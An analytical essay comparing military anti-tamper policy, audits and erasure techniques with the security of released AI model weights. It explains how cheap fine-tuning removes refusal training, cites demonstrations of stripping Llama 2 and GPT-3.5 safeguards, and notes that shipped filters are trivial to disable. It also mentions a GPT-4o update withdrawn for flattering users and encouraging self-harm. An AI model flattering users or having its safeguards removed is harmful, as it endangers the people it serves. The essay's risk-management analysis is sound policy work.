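# Anti-tamper engineering for captured military hardware and its lessons for released AI model weights

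## Captured equipment and released weights as security problems

Anti-tamper engineering is meant to prevent or delay an opponent's exploitation of critical information in a weapon system. An opponent can exploit captured equipment by copying it, devising countermeasures against it or altering it for its own use. Armed forces pay for anti-tamper engineering because they expect to lose equipment. Aircraft come down in unfriendly countries, soldiers abandon vehicles, and weapons sold to a friendly government can end up with an unfriendly one.

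Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem when they publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model. Most people do so for ordinary purposes, but a few want the model to do things its developer trained it not to do, and they can work on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they are doing.

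A missile's designers must build in every protection before it leaves the factory, just as a model's developers must finish theirs before they upload the weights. After that, an opponent who has the missile or the weights can work on them for as long as it wants. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese model developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open releases "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model later but cannot close a published one. If anything, attacking a model is easier, because a captor with a single missile can ruin it by opening it carelessly, whereas someone who ruins a copy of a model can start again from the original file.

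### What a captor wants from a weapon

Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, an article for managers of American weapons programmes, write that an opponent might take a captured system apart to defeat it, to improve on it, or to transfer its technology. They illustrate the first reason with an invented case. An uncrewed aircraft's engine fails, and it crashes deep in enemy territory with an undamaged air-to-air missile on board. The missile has an advantage because its software copes with the enemy's jamming. If the enemy extracts that software from the processor, it can update its jammers, and every missile of that type loses much of its value, including those still in American depots, which is a far greater loss than the one missile. Huber and Scott advise that in most cases the owner must assume an opponent has compromised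 whatever it has obtained.

Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes a case of the third kind, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber. The United States had refused every Soviet request for the aircraft. In 1944, three B-29s from the war against Japan came down at Vladivostok, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet fighting Japan, kept them. The designer Andrei Tupolev had one dismantled, kept a second on the ground as a reference and left the third flying. His engineers analysed and photographed some 105,000 parts, and more than 900 factories and institutes worked on the copy. The first Tu-4, as the Soviets named it, left the assembly line in 1947, less than two years after the project began, and the fleet eventually reached 845.

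Copying the bomber still took a lot of work after the Soviets had it. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings. Soviet plants could not roll aluminium to the American thickness, the substitute engines overheated, and agents had to buy the oversized tyres on the war surplus market in the West. By 1954 jet aircraft had made the copies obsolete, and the Soviet air force was dismantling the fleet. Meanwhile, the Soviets had simply used the third captured B-29, which flew for nearly a decade and once carried an experimental rocket aircraft aloft.

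Someone who captures a model's weights can reproduce the finished product by copying a file, without a factory and without repeating the expensive training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Using the weights also requires knowing the model's architecture, the structure in which the numbers fit together, but RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and noted that an attacker might infer it from them.

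### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model is a very large calculation. Text enters it as numbers, passes through many layers of simple units, and leaves as a prediction of what text should come next. The weights are the strengths of the connections between these units. Someone who opened the weights file would find "just arrays of numbers" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), with no readable instructions and no line of code that contains the model's rules of conduct.

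A model gets its weights from training, in which a program gives it an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, one step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The first and largest stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

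Fine-tuning continues a model's training on far fewer examples, chosen for a purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. Each step uses the same arithmetic as the original training, but fine-tuning costs little because the model already has most of the ability it needs.

Refusal training is fine-tuning too. A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Its developer therefore trains it further on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines such requests reliably. This changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but leaves much of the knowledge in place. The knowledge and the habit of refusing are stored in the same weights, so there is no separate part to lock, and anyone who can train the model further can undo the refusal training.

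Fine-tuning is the most common form of tampering, which here means changing a model's weights or internal activity to remove safeguards or restore harmful abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several demonstrations, including one from 2023 in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

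*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that none of this is peculiar to open weights. Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's own servers, and researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that way with ten examples, for less than twenty cents. On this view, restricting open releases would not fix the deeper weakness. *MAIAM* concedes that closed models share the weakness but holds that removing safety training is "far cheaper and irreversible" once weights are public. The prices in the two papers hardly support "cheaper", although they concern different models. The case for "irreversible" is much stronger. A company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples, keep filtering the altered model's answers and close the account, none of which it can do once it has published the weights.

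A filter is a program separate from the main model's weights, and is often a smaller model. It checks each request before it reaches the main model or each answer before it reaches the user. When a company runs the whole system, every request passes through its filter. If the company instead ships the filter alongside downloadable weights, the user can run the model without it, which takes no skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release and "trivial" to disable. Filters are useful to honest operators, such as a firm that builds a customer service on an open model and does not want it abused. Even for them, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out, a filter does nothing to stop someone from changing the weights.

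### Four situations

People often talk about "losing control" of a weapon or a model without distinguishing who has the object or what the owner can still do about it.

| Situation | Who holds the object | Does it contain a secret? | Can the owner recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured device | An opponent, in place of the owner | Often: its design, software or stored keys | No, short of retaking or destroying it |
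| Exported equipment | A foreign buyer, with the seller's consent | Yes, unless the seller left the sensitive parts out | Only with the buyer's cooperation |
| Stolen weights | The thief and the owner, each with a full copy | Yes: the weights themselves | No |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | No | No; websites can only stop offering the file |

The owner of a captured aircraft usually knows that it failed to return, and can start changing tactics or software before the captor has finished studying it. Export, by contrast, is the owner's choice. Huber and Scott, writing when American policy had come to favour such sales, list the seller's gains as lower unit costs from larger production runs and allies whose equipment works with its own. Exports also leave sensitive technology for years in places the seller does not guard, although the seller can choose the buyer and decide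 in advance which technology to include.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner of stolen weights may not know of the theft. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. However, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by early 2024, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could be worse than published ones. Closed models are on average more capable, and a thief might get them without any of the mitigations of a planned release. A developer that never meant to release the weights may have relied heavily on filters, which stay behind on its servers.

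Theft of closed weights resembles the military problem more closely than open release does, because closed weights are a secret inside a machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, accordingly proposes hardware-enforced protection for them. RAND's study of how to guard weights excludes published models, on the grounds that securing a particular copy has no value once everyone can have one.

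Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall released weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Sites that host models can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

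### Keeping a secret and preventing misuse

Anti-tamper mostly protects secrets. Huber and Scott describe its goal as preserving the combat advantage of American forces by hindering exploitation and the development of countermeasures, and they tell programme managers that a system without critical technology needs no anti-tamper. By that rule an ordinary rifle needs none, although whoever picks it up can fire it immediately. The designer can also take the drastic step of making the sensitive part of a captured missile destroy itself. This keeps the secret safe, and the owner doesn't need the missile to fly again.

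The developer of an open-weight model cannot use that option. It has published the weights for people to use, and Tse and colleagues describe uses that include research requiring access to a model's internals, work on data that must stay on the premises, and adaptation to languages that the large companies neglect. The developer wants to preserve these uses while preventing a few harmful ones. But many legitimate users need fine-tuning, which is also the attacker's main tool, so a measure that blocked every change to the weights would stop both.

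The two aims also differ in how far a failure spreads. A captor that learns a military secret has good reason to keep it, but someone who strips the safeguards from a model can post the altered version online for people with no skill in tampering to use. Tse and colleagues make this point about a single modification, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. For now, size gives the largest open models some protection, because running or fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, though these are also the actors best able to do serious harm.

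The two literatures reach similar conclusions about what protection can achieve. Huber and Scott write that no anti-tamper technique is foolproof, and Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work onerous. Delay is worth more for military hardware than for model weights. A hardware secret only has to last until the weapon is obsolete, as the short career of the Tu-4 suggests, but knowledge of how to cause mass harm may not go out of date as quickly.

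Secrecy and misuse are hard to separate in one case, that of a model that has learned detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens and has then been trained to refuse questions about them. Such a model resembles an exported weapon with the sensitive component still inside. The knowledge is not the developer's secret in the military sense, because others could collect the same training data, but the developer still wants to keep it from some of the people who hold the model. The military options of leaving the component out or making it very hard to extract are therefore relevant again. Casper and colleagues begin their list of technical remedies with the first option, filtering hazardous material out of the training data, and observe that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

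## Prevention, delay, detection and response in military anti-tamper policy

Huber and Scott warn that no anti-tamper technique is foolproof, and official American policy likewise allows for delay as well as prevention. The Department of Defense's current directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), or Directive 5200.47E, defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" exploitation. It protects critical program information (CPI), the elements of a system whose compromise would deprive American forces of an advantage. The directive covers both weapons for American use and versions for export.

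Delaying the opponent is enough to meet this definition. A decade earlier, *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had stated more bluntly that anti-tamper techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and described their purpose as delaying or discouraging it.

Neither document gives a figure for how long the delay should last, but the department's definition of harm suggests comparing the delay with the time the United States would need to recover. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (Instruction 5200.39, 2015) counts the time and resources needed to regain the US advantage among the consequences of a compromise. Suppose an opponent needs *D* years to extract a secret from a captured missile, and the United States needs *R* years from the loss to field something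 that no longer depends on that secret. The opponent benefits for up to *R* − *D* years if *D* is smaller than *R*, but learns only about an old missile if *D* is larger. The formula is not the department's, but it shows why a delay can be worth paying for even when everyone expects the protection to fail eventually.

### Deter, impede, detect, respond

The department's stated policy is to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" the exploitation of CPI. The directive does not define the four verbs individually, so this section uses their ordinary meanings in security engineering. The example is Huber and Scott's missile, which an enemy obtains intact with valuable anti-jamming software on board.

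| Verb | Meaning | With the captured missile |
|---|---|---|
| Deter | Persuade the opponent that an attempt is not worth making | The captor has only one missile, expects to ruin it by opening it, and leaves it shut |
| Impede | Make an attempt cost more time, money or skill | Encryption scrambles the software and a coating covers the chip, so extraction takes years instead of weeks |
| Detect | Register that someone is making an attempt | A sensor trips when someone opens the casing |
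| Respond | Act on the detection to limit what the opponent gains | The missile erases the key that unscrambles its software |

Deterrence depends on what the captor believes, so it may fail against a captor that has ten missiles to spare or has never heard of the protection. Encryption slows down even a captor that didn't expect it. Detection achieves nothing by itself in this example because no American is there to hear an alarm, so the missile has to respond on its own. The government can also respond when the equipment was exported. The Department of Defense makes its under secretary for policy responsible for changing international policy, where appropriate, after a tamper event.

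A file of published weights has no sensor and does nothing until somebody runs it. The developer can try to deter or impede tampering, but anything like detection and response would have to happen within the fine-tuning computation.

### Consequence and exposure

Under the directive, protection depends on the consequence of a compromise and the system's expected exposure. The Department of Defense defines exposure as the likelihood that an adversary will be able to obtain the end-item, meaning the finished equipment, and treats the operational environment as the main factor in that likelihood. Protection must also be cost-effective, and anti-tamper is one of several options, for use "when warranted".

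If a radar at an air base in Nebraska and a drone that flies over hostile territory run the same signal-processing software, the consequence of losing it is identical, but the drone is far more exposed and deserves more protection. A cheap field radio with old electronics might be even more exposed and still need no anti-tamper, because an opponent would learn nothing useful from it. The instruction adds another factor, the threat, which it defines as an adversary's interest and skill in obtaining the information.

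Exposure is certain for a published model, so the developer only has to judge how much harm the model could do and how capable the people who want to misuse it are.

### From identification to export

Woods (2023), the Pentagon's anti-tamper director, breaks the process into six questions in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*: what capability American or partner forces require, what needs protection, how much protection it needs, how to protect it, whether the finished system has that protection, and whether the department can field or export the capability.

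To identify CPI, engineers break the system down to the lowest level they can and look for attributes that exceed set thresholds for advanced or unique capability. Some CPI originates in the programme itself, and some comes in components that another programme developed. Target coordinates, known weaknesses and unmodified commercial products are not CPI, although other rules may protect them. In Woods's example of a programmable chip, the sensitive code may be stored on a developer's computer, on the device that loads it and on the chip, but only the code on the chip is a candidate for anti-tamper.

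The programme then rates each item, and the consequence of its compromise sets the level of protection. The programme records the result in an anti-tamper plan, which also covers the technical concept, the chosen protections, how they will be evaluated and how cryptographic keys will be managed. According to Woods (2022), *Critical Program Information Identification*, a concept version is due 105 days before Milestone A, the first of three formal decision points in a major programme. Initial and final versions follow as the design matures.

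The Secretary of the Air Force is the "executive agent" for anti-tamper, running it on behalf of the whole Department of Defense. The department requires the secretary to assess each plan and advise in writing, at the appropriate milestone, whether it is adequate. The National Security Agency confirms that the cryptography matches the required level of anti-tamper. It makes sense to check cryptography and anti-tamper together, since a strong cipher is of little use if a captor can read the key off the chip.

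Once the protections are in the system, people from outside the programme evaluate them. Woods describes an expert review of the final design, after which the reviewers send the programme a report and a summary memo "to support risk acceptance". The official in charge uses the report to see how much risk remains and decide whether to accept it. A favourable report therefore does not certify that nobody can get in.

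The Air Force secretary must confirm that a system containing CPI meets the anti-tamper requirements before it goes abroad. This check is separate from export licensing. The Department of Defense presents anti-tamper as a way to make foreign sales possible while protecting American and foreign investment. A foreign request can restart a programme's anti-tamper process, because officials who review the proposed sale may identify more items to protect.

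Anti-tamper work continues after the equipment enters service. Woods lists events that should make a programme reconsider its protection, including a known compromise, a more skilled adversary, a move to a different operating environment, and commercial products that catch up with the military one. The programme may then strengthen the protection or drop the CPI designation. An army can refit the missiles still in its depots, but a developer cannot add protection to weights it has already released.

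### From the 1999 memorandum to the current text

The department coined the term "critical program information" in 1997. In February 1999, its under secretary for acquisition told the military services in a memorandum to use anti-tamper techniques. Another memorandum in 2000 called for routine assessments of whether a system had critical technologies that needed protection, and a third, in January 2001, made the Air Force the executive agent.

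GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up to its 2004 audit, reports that an anti-tamper official from one of the services said programme managers might disregard policy memoranda as too high-level and broad. GAO recommended department-wide direction with settled definitions. The department refused, saying its under secretary for intelligence was already updating the relevant policy document.

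A revised Instruction 5200.39 came out that July. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting "Critical Program Information" Within DoD* reported that the instruction defined CPI very broadly, to include elements whose compromise could "significantly alter program direction". Disrupting a development schedule could meet that test. The May 2015 version tied CPI to warfighters' technical advantage and gave algorithms and specific hardware on the system as examples. Directive 5200.47E, the first devoted to anti-tamper, followed in September 2015 and cancelled the memoranda of 1999 and 2001.

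The directive has hardly changed since. Its latest amendment, in December 2020, only moved responsibility to the under secretary for research and engineering. In November 2022 Woods told an industry conference that an update was under way to clarify who handles hands-on threats to equipment outside American control. He also proposed a new term, "technology advantage elements", for CPI that sits on the end-item. A year later he instead proposed keeping the term CPI and giving it one overarching definition. The term appeared in more than 100 department and service documents, some of which used the 2008 definition and others neither that nor the current one.

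No revision had appeared by mid-2026. The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) publishes an official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, which has entries as late as June 2026 and still shows the 2015 directive with its 2020 amendment. Its *DoW Instructions* has entries up to 1 September 2026 and shows Instruction 5200.39 unchanged since October 2020.

### What the auditors found

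For its 2004 report, GAO collected information from 17 weapons programmes. Twelve said they had critical technologies, GAO's term for what needed protection, and GAO studied six of the twelve in depth. For the 2008 report, it interviewed officials from 14 programme offices, seven of them in structured interviews. These samples are small and hand-picked, so they illustrate how the policy could go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it did.

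The problems began when programme managers had to decide which technologies were critical. One manager in the 2004 audit counted 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another counted an entire system as one critical technology, which the agency broke down into about 15. A third thought the programme needed no anti-tamper because none of its critical technologies were classified, although the policy covered unclassified technology too. This third case is probably the most worrying in either report, because the programme's office estimated that 30 of its systems had been lost in military operations, and the department had reported that foreigners were trying to reverse engineer the technology.

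Four years later the services still disagreed about what the terms meant. The executive agent's office took CPI to include all critical technologies, while the Army counted only state-of-the-art ones. The Navy used "CPI" for software and "critical technologies" for hardware. One Air Force office spent two years trying different methods before it had a list.

GAO reported that one office had received several threat assessments that sometimes contradicted one another, leaving the office to work out the threat for itself. Underestimating the threat leaves the technology open to reverse engineering, while overestimating it makes the programme pay for more protection than it needs. A Defense Intelligence Agency group that produced such assessments could not complete any for about six months in 2006.

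Most of the programmes GAO visited for the 2004 report had seen their costs rise or expected them to. Anti-tamper added an estimated 10 per cent to the unit cost of one upgrade, and another programme said it needed a budget increase of 10 per cent, or $56 million. A third received a contractor's estimate of $35 million, declined some of the proposed techniques and signed for $12.5 million. Its officials said the work still contributed to a six-month delay. A fourth expected to spend $87 million protecting two technologies, half of it on testing, but only if it received approval to export the system.

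Adding anti-tamper protection late made matters worse. Several of the programmes with large cost increases or delays had first tried to add it during development or afterwards. One team applied a protective coating without consulting the teams working on other parts of the system, and nobody found the resulting problems until just before production. The coating caused malfunctions, so the programme obtained a temporary waiver to test the system without it. Another programme tried a generic coating, which also made its system malfunction. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating and other protections that worked.

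A third programme needed a technique for miniature components that was running four years late. In the meantime, American personnel had to guard the equipment abroad and keep it in a locked room. Defence officials conceded that these precautions could be less reliable than anti-tamper, and they give no protection once an opponent has captured the room.

The department has since tried to start anti-tamper work earlier. Instruction 5000.83, issued in 2020 and reprinted in the Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022), makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for ensuring that a new system's capability requirements include anti-tamper. A programme that follows this rule should learn the cost of anti-tamper before its design is nearly finished.

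Programmes may not know how much protection they need. When GAO asked in 2008, four of five programmes that had reached this stage had difficulty deciding how much was enough. One official feared that the chosen protection might not stop reverse engineering. The Missile Defense Agency had built a risk model for such decisions, but the executive agent and the services found it too long and complex.

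### Horizontal protection

The services protected shared technology unevenly, and no single programme could fix this. An intelligence official told GAO that two services used the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. The other eventually did the same, but the official thought the problem could happen again. In 2008 GAO found that one programme had identified CPI on its system, while the programme for a similar system in another service had identified none and so had no plans for anti-tamper. Contractors who worked for several services had noticed such differences and asked about them.

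Suppose missiles A and B contain the same guidance algorithm, and an opponent would need five years to extract it from A but six months to extract it from B. If the opponent can obtain both missiles, the algorithm stays secret for six months, and the extra money spent protecting A does not keep it secret any longer. In general, a secret shared by several systems lasts for the shortest of their extraction times, which here is min(*T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>B</sub>).

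The Department of Defense uses horizontal protection, which it defines as a consistent level of protection for similar critical programme information (CPI) in more than one programme, including CPI that one programme inherits from another. This depends on horizontal identification, a formal process through which different programmes agree on what counts as CPI. Each service and agency must enter its CPI in the shared Acquisition Security Database and use the database to compare programmes. The Secretary of the Air Force analyses anti-tamper across the department and reports discrepancies to the officials who approve programmes.

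This is a real improvement on 2008, when GAO found that the Navy was building a database of critical information but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency were not contributing to it. The agency objected that its information was too highly classified for the system. Secrecy still complicates matters, because special access programmes, which have extra limits on who may know about them, follow their own rules where these conflict with the instruction.

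A central register also cannot help if programmes disagree about what belongs in it. In 2022, Woods presented complaints from the National Defense Industrial Association, including that CPI identification is "often not accurate, consistent, or repeatable". The association also warned that money spent on protecting old technology leaves less for new capability. Contractors stand to benefit from simpler rules, but the department took the complaint seriously enough to set up a working group on how to identify CPI and when to remove the designation.

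The problem is harder for open-weight models. If two models can give the same help with a dangerous task and only one is difficult to tamper with, an attacker will download the other. The American military services answer to one secretary, who can order them to consult the same database, but no single authority can give such an order to competing AI companies in different countries.

### What outsiders cannot judge

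The anti-tamper techniques used on a particular weapon are usually classified, because disclosure could help an opponent defeat them, and some are under special access restrictions. Managers record their decisions in a classified annex to the programme's protection plan. The department's database of current techniques was also classified when GAO described it in 2004, and in its 2008 report GAO withheld the names of the programmes it had studied.

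GAO did not evaluate whether any programme's protection was sufficient. An outsider can therefore learn the rules, some of the costs and many of the administrative failures, but not how long a particular laboratory would need to defeat a particular missile's protection. Neither audit describes any attempt by a captor to defeat a protected system. The absence of such accounts is poor evidence that the protections work, because a captor that succeeds has good reason to keep quiet and the department would have reason to classify the loss.

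Secrecy also caused problems inside the department. The anti-tamper handbook for programme managers contained classified information, so officials had to check that an office could store it safely before sending a copy. GAO found that some programme managers did not know the handbook existed.

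## Erasing secrets and destroying equipment on capture

The most direct way to keep a secret from a captor is to get rid of it before capture. Outsiders cannot inspect a particular weapon's anti-tamper techniques, but they can sometimes learn what a captor found, and four captures between 2001 and 2026 give some evidence about this approach.

Zeroization erases cryptographic keys and other stored secrets so that nobody can recover them. It leaves the equipment intact, so a zeroized radio will work again once someone loads new keys. In physical self-destruction, a device permanently wrecks itself, or at least the part that holds the secret. Destruction by the crew depends on people with tools, time and training, who might take an axe to a computer or throw it into the sea. They might also zeroize a radio by pressing a button, so one emergency can involve several methods.

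The right method depends on the secret. Keys and software are data, which a device can erase without harming anything else. The shape of an aircraft or the alloy in its engine is part of the object, so the owner can hide it only by destroying the object or preventing its capture.

### What erasure needs

A small secret is much easier to erase than a large one. A typical cryptographic key is only 128 bits long, and a chip can overwrite it almost instantly. Designers can therefore encrypt a device's software and data with a key, so that the device only has to erase the key. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, so a captor who tried a trillion of them every second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one.

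An AI model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. A storage drive that writes two gigabytes a second would take 70 seconds to overwrite it, which may be longer than a crashing drone has. If the drone stores the model in encrypted form, erasing the 16-byte key has the same effect. This works only if the captor cannot get the key from anywhere else and the drone leaves no unencrypted copy in its working memory, where the model has to be while it runs.

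Something must also trigger the erasure. A crew member can do it if there is a crew, or a distant operator can send a command if the radio link still works. A sensor can detect someone opening the case but not a change of possession, so a captor can take the device to a laboratory and plan an approach before opening it. A designer could have the device erase itself whenever it loses contact with its owner, but then a radio failure would also trigger the erasure.

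Overwriting memory takes electricity, and a missile may sit in a depot for decades before anyone captures it. Some devices avoid this problem by keeping the key in memory that loses its contents without power. A small battery preserves the key, and the tamper sensor only has to disconnect the battery to erase it. But the key is also lost if the battery runs down.

False alarms limit how sensitive a trigger can be. Suppose an army has 10,000 radios and loses five a year to the enemy. If each radio's tamper sensor goes off by mistake once in a hundred years, the army will have 100 false alarms a year, or 20 for every real capture. In general, automatic erasure is worth having if

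*c* × *p* × *V* > *f* × *L*,

where *c* is the yearly chance that the enemy captures a given device, *p* is the chance that the trigger then works in time, *V* is the value of keeping the secret, *f* is the yearly number of false alarms per device, and *L* is the cost of each one. The numbers for the radios are invented, but they show why zeroization is easier to justify than self-destruction. After a false alarm, a soldier with spare keys can reload a zeroized radio in minutes. A radio that destroys itself is scrap, and its owner may have needed it at that moment.

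### Erasure in the public standard

*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019, is the current version of the American government's public requirements for the hardware or software that holds keys and carries out encryption. It covers sensitive but unclassified information, so it does not show how the military protects its most secret equipment. However, the working group that devised its four increasingly strict levels for the original 1994 standard had in mind places ranging from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location", which would include a battlefield.

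FIPS 140-3 leaves most of the technical detail to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The data it protects are called "sensitive security parameters", and include both critical and public parameters, according to the *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) from the testing laboratory atsec. A secret key is critical because it must stay confidential. Anyone may read a public key, but an attacker who could replace it might trick the module into trusting the wrong party.

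NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a running list of changes to its guidance, places "procedural" zeroization at Level 1, the lowest level. At that level, an operator can erase the secrets by following instructions, while higher levels need a mechanism that works without an operator. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a primer from the chip company, a module that detects tampering should immediately zeroize all its unprotected parameters, meaning those not stored in encrypted form. Level 3 covers attempts to get inside through openings. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure, so drilling through a blank wall should trigger erasure just as lifting the lid would.

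Attackers can also expose a module to abnormal conditions, such as extreme temperatures or the wrong voltage, hoping it will malfunction and reveal something. At Level 3 the manufacturer can either build in protection against such conditions or test the module rigorously, but at Level 4 it must build in the protection. Such protection makes the problem of false alarms worse, because a module that erases its keys when it gets too cold may do so in its owner's unheated truck. NIST was still working on this part of the standard in November 2026, when it published new guidance on environmental testing.

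NIST warns that certified conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and says the main goal of a security system is to make an attack cost more than it could yield. This is similar to the Pentagon's view of anti-tamper as a source of delay, and it leaves the owner to judge whether a foreign intelligence service would spend that much.

### Electronics that fall apart

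In 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, started a programme on physically self-destructing electronics called Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR). Armed forces scatter small sensors and radios over battlefields and can rarely collect them all afterwards. DARPA wanted electronics that worked as well as ordinary ones until a trigger made them break up or dissolve.

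In 2014 IBM won a contract of about $3.5 million to develop a chip on a glass base that would shatter into powder. The following year PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, demonstrated a chip on toughened glass. When a laser shone on a light sensor, a small heater came on and the glass burst into tiny pieces. The glass was made with enough internal stress to shatter it, so the device needed only enough electricity to start the first crack.

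This is an ingenious answer to the power problem, but it still needs a trigger, either a signal from the owner or a sensor that can recognise capture. A false alarm also destroys the chip. A stage demonstration proves that the chip can shatter on command, but it is much harder to prove that thousands of chips will survive years of heat, vibration and rough handling without shattering on their own.

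### The EP-3 in China, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with an American EP-3E, a Navy aircraft that intercepted radio and radar signals. The pilot landed the damaged aircraft at Lingshui, a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, with 24 people and a large amount of secret equipment on board. China held the crew for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces.

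The best evidence about the loss is the *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, which a joint team from the U.S. Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA) finished in July 2001. The team interviewed the crew, examined the returned aircraft and recreated in a laboratory the crew's attempts at destruction. The report was secret until The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) described it. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had obtained a copy.

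The crew meant to get rid of two kinds of secret, with very different results. The first was cryptographic material, the keys and codebooks that protected American communications. The crew threw an estimated 95 per cent of it out of the aircraft. Sixteen encryption devices stayed on board. The crew zeroized them all, overwriting the memory that held the keys several times, but did not physically destroy any. The investigators considered the zeroizing "100 percent effective". China got the devices, but the same types had already fallen into other hands, and components of one type had appeared on internet auction sites. The NSA had designed the devices on the assumption that an enemy would eventually have one.

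The crew also left 16 keys and codebooks on paper. They had no shredder, so they tore the paper by hand and scattered it around the cabin. American experts later showed they could reassemble key tape torn this way. But keys normally changed every day, and their owners had replaced all but one of those at risk within 15 hours of the landing. The exception was a worldwide key for authenticating GPS signals, which had some 250,000 users and took 11 days to replace.

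Replacing a key protects only later messages. If China had recorded American transmissions on 31 March and 1 April and then pieced the torn keys together, it could have read some of those transmissions. The investigators thought China would have gained little, because it was a weekend and most of the traffic had short-lived tactical value.

The second kind of secret was the intelligence equipment and the manuals and notes that went with it. The software on the two most sensitive computers was not encrypted in a way that let the crew protect it by erasing a key. The crew dropped laptops, stamped on them and bent them over a chair. The aircraft's fire axe was too blunt and its handle too short to be much use. The investigators concluded that everything on both sensitive computers was compromised, including source code that could help China extend the software.

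Both computers came back with shattered hard drives, but the investigators believed that China, rather than the crew, had smashed them after reading them. For one of the computers, the laboratory tried to reproduce the damage using the crew's methods and could not harm the drive. The condition of a recovered device is therefore poor evidence of what a captor learned from it.

The investigators rated the harm to American cryptography as low, meaning the United States could recover with a normal level of effort. They rated the harm to tactical signals intelligence as medium, meaning significant but recoverable with concerted effort. Both ratings assumed the worst case, in which China would exploit everything it had obtained. But nobody had kept a complete inventory of the secrets on board, so the team may not have known about every loss.

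The investigators praised the pilot, although some critics thought he should have ditched the aircraft in the sea. But the investigators also concluded that there had been time to throw out every sensitive item. The collision and the landing were 29 minutes apart according to their log, or about 40 according to The Intercept. The crew then spent roughly another 25 minutes on the ground before leaving the aircraft. However, only one of them had ever taken part in an emergency destruction drill in flight, according to The Intercept, and for the first part of the descent they were preparing to bail out.

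The Navy had also sent the crew up with too much to destroy, including nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages for dates after the flight. Their squadron owned an electronic device that could hold many keys and erase them quickly, but had left it behind. The investigators recommended carrying less and encrypting laptops, so that intelligence equipment would be as safe to lose as the encryption devices already were.

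Later evidence has not settled how serious the loss was. In 2010 Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker that American officials had realised its full extent only in late 2008, when they intercepted Chinese messages containing details of American naval movements. As The Intercept points out, Hersh did not explain why anyone connected those messages with the EP-3. The finding about zeroization seems better supported than the one about intelligence, because the NSA knew exactly how its encryption devices worked and could replace the keys.

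### Two drones in Iranian hands

A drone has no crew to press a button that erases its secrets or to throw a codebook into the sea. Iran is known to have captured two American drones largely intact, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether their secrets were erased or their sensitive equipment destroyed by some other means.

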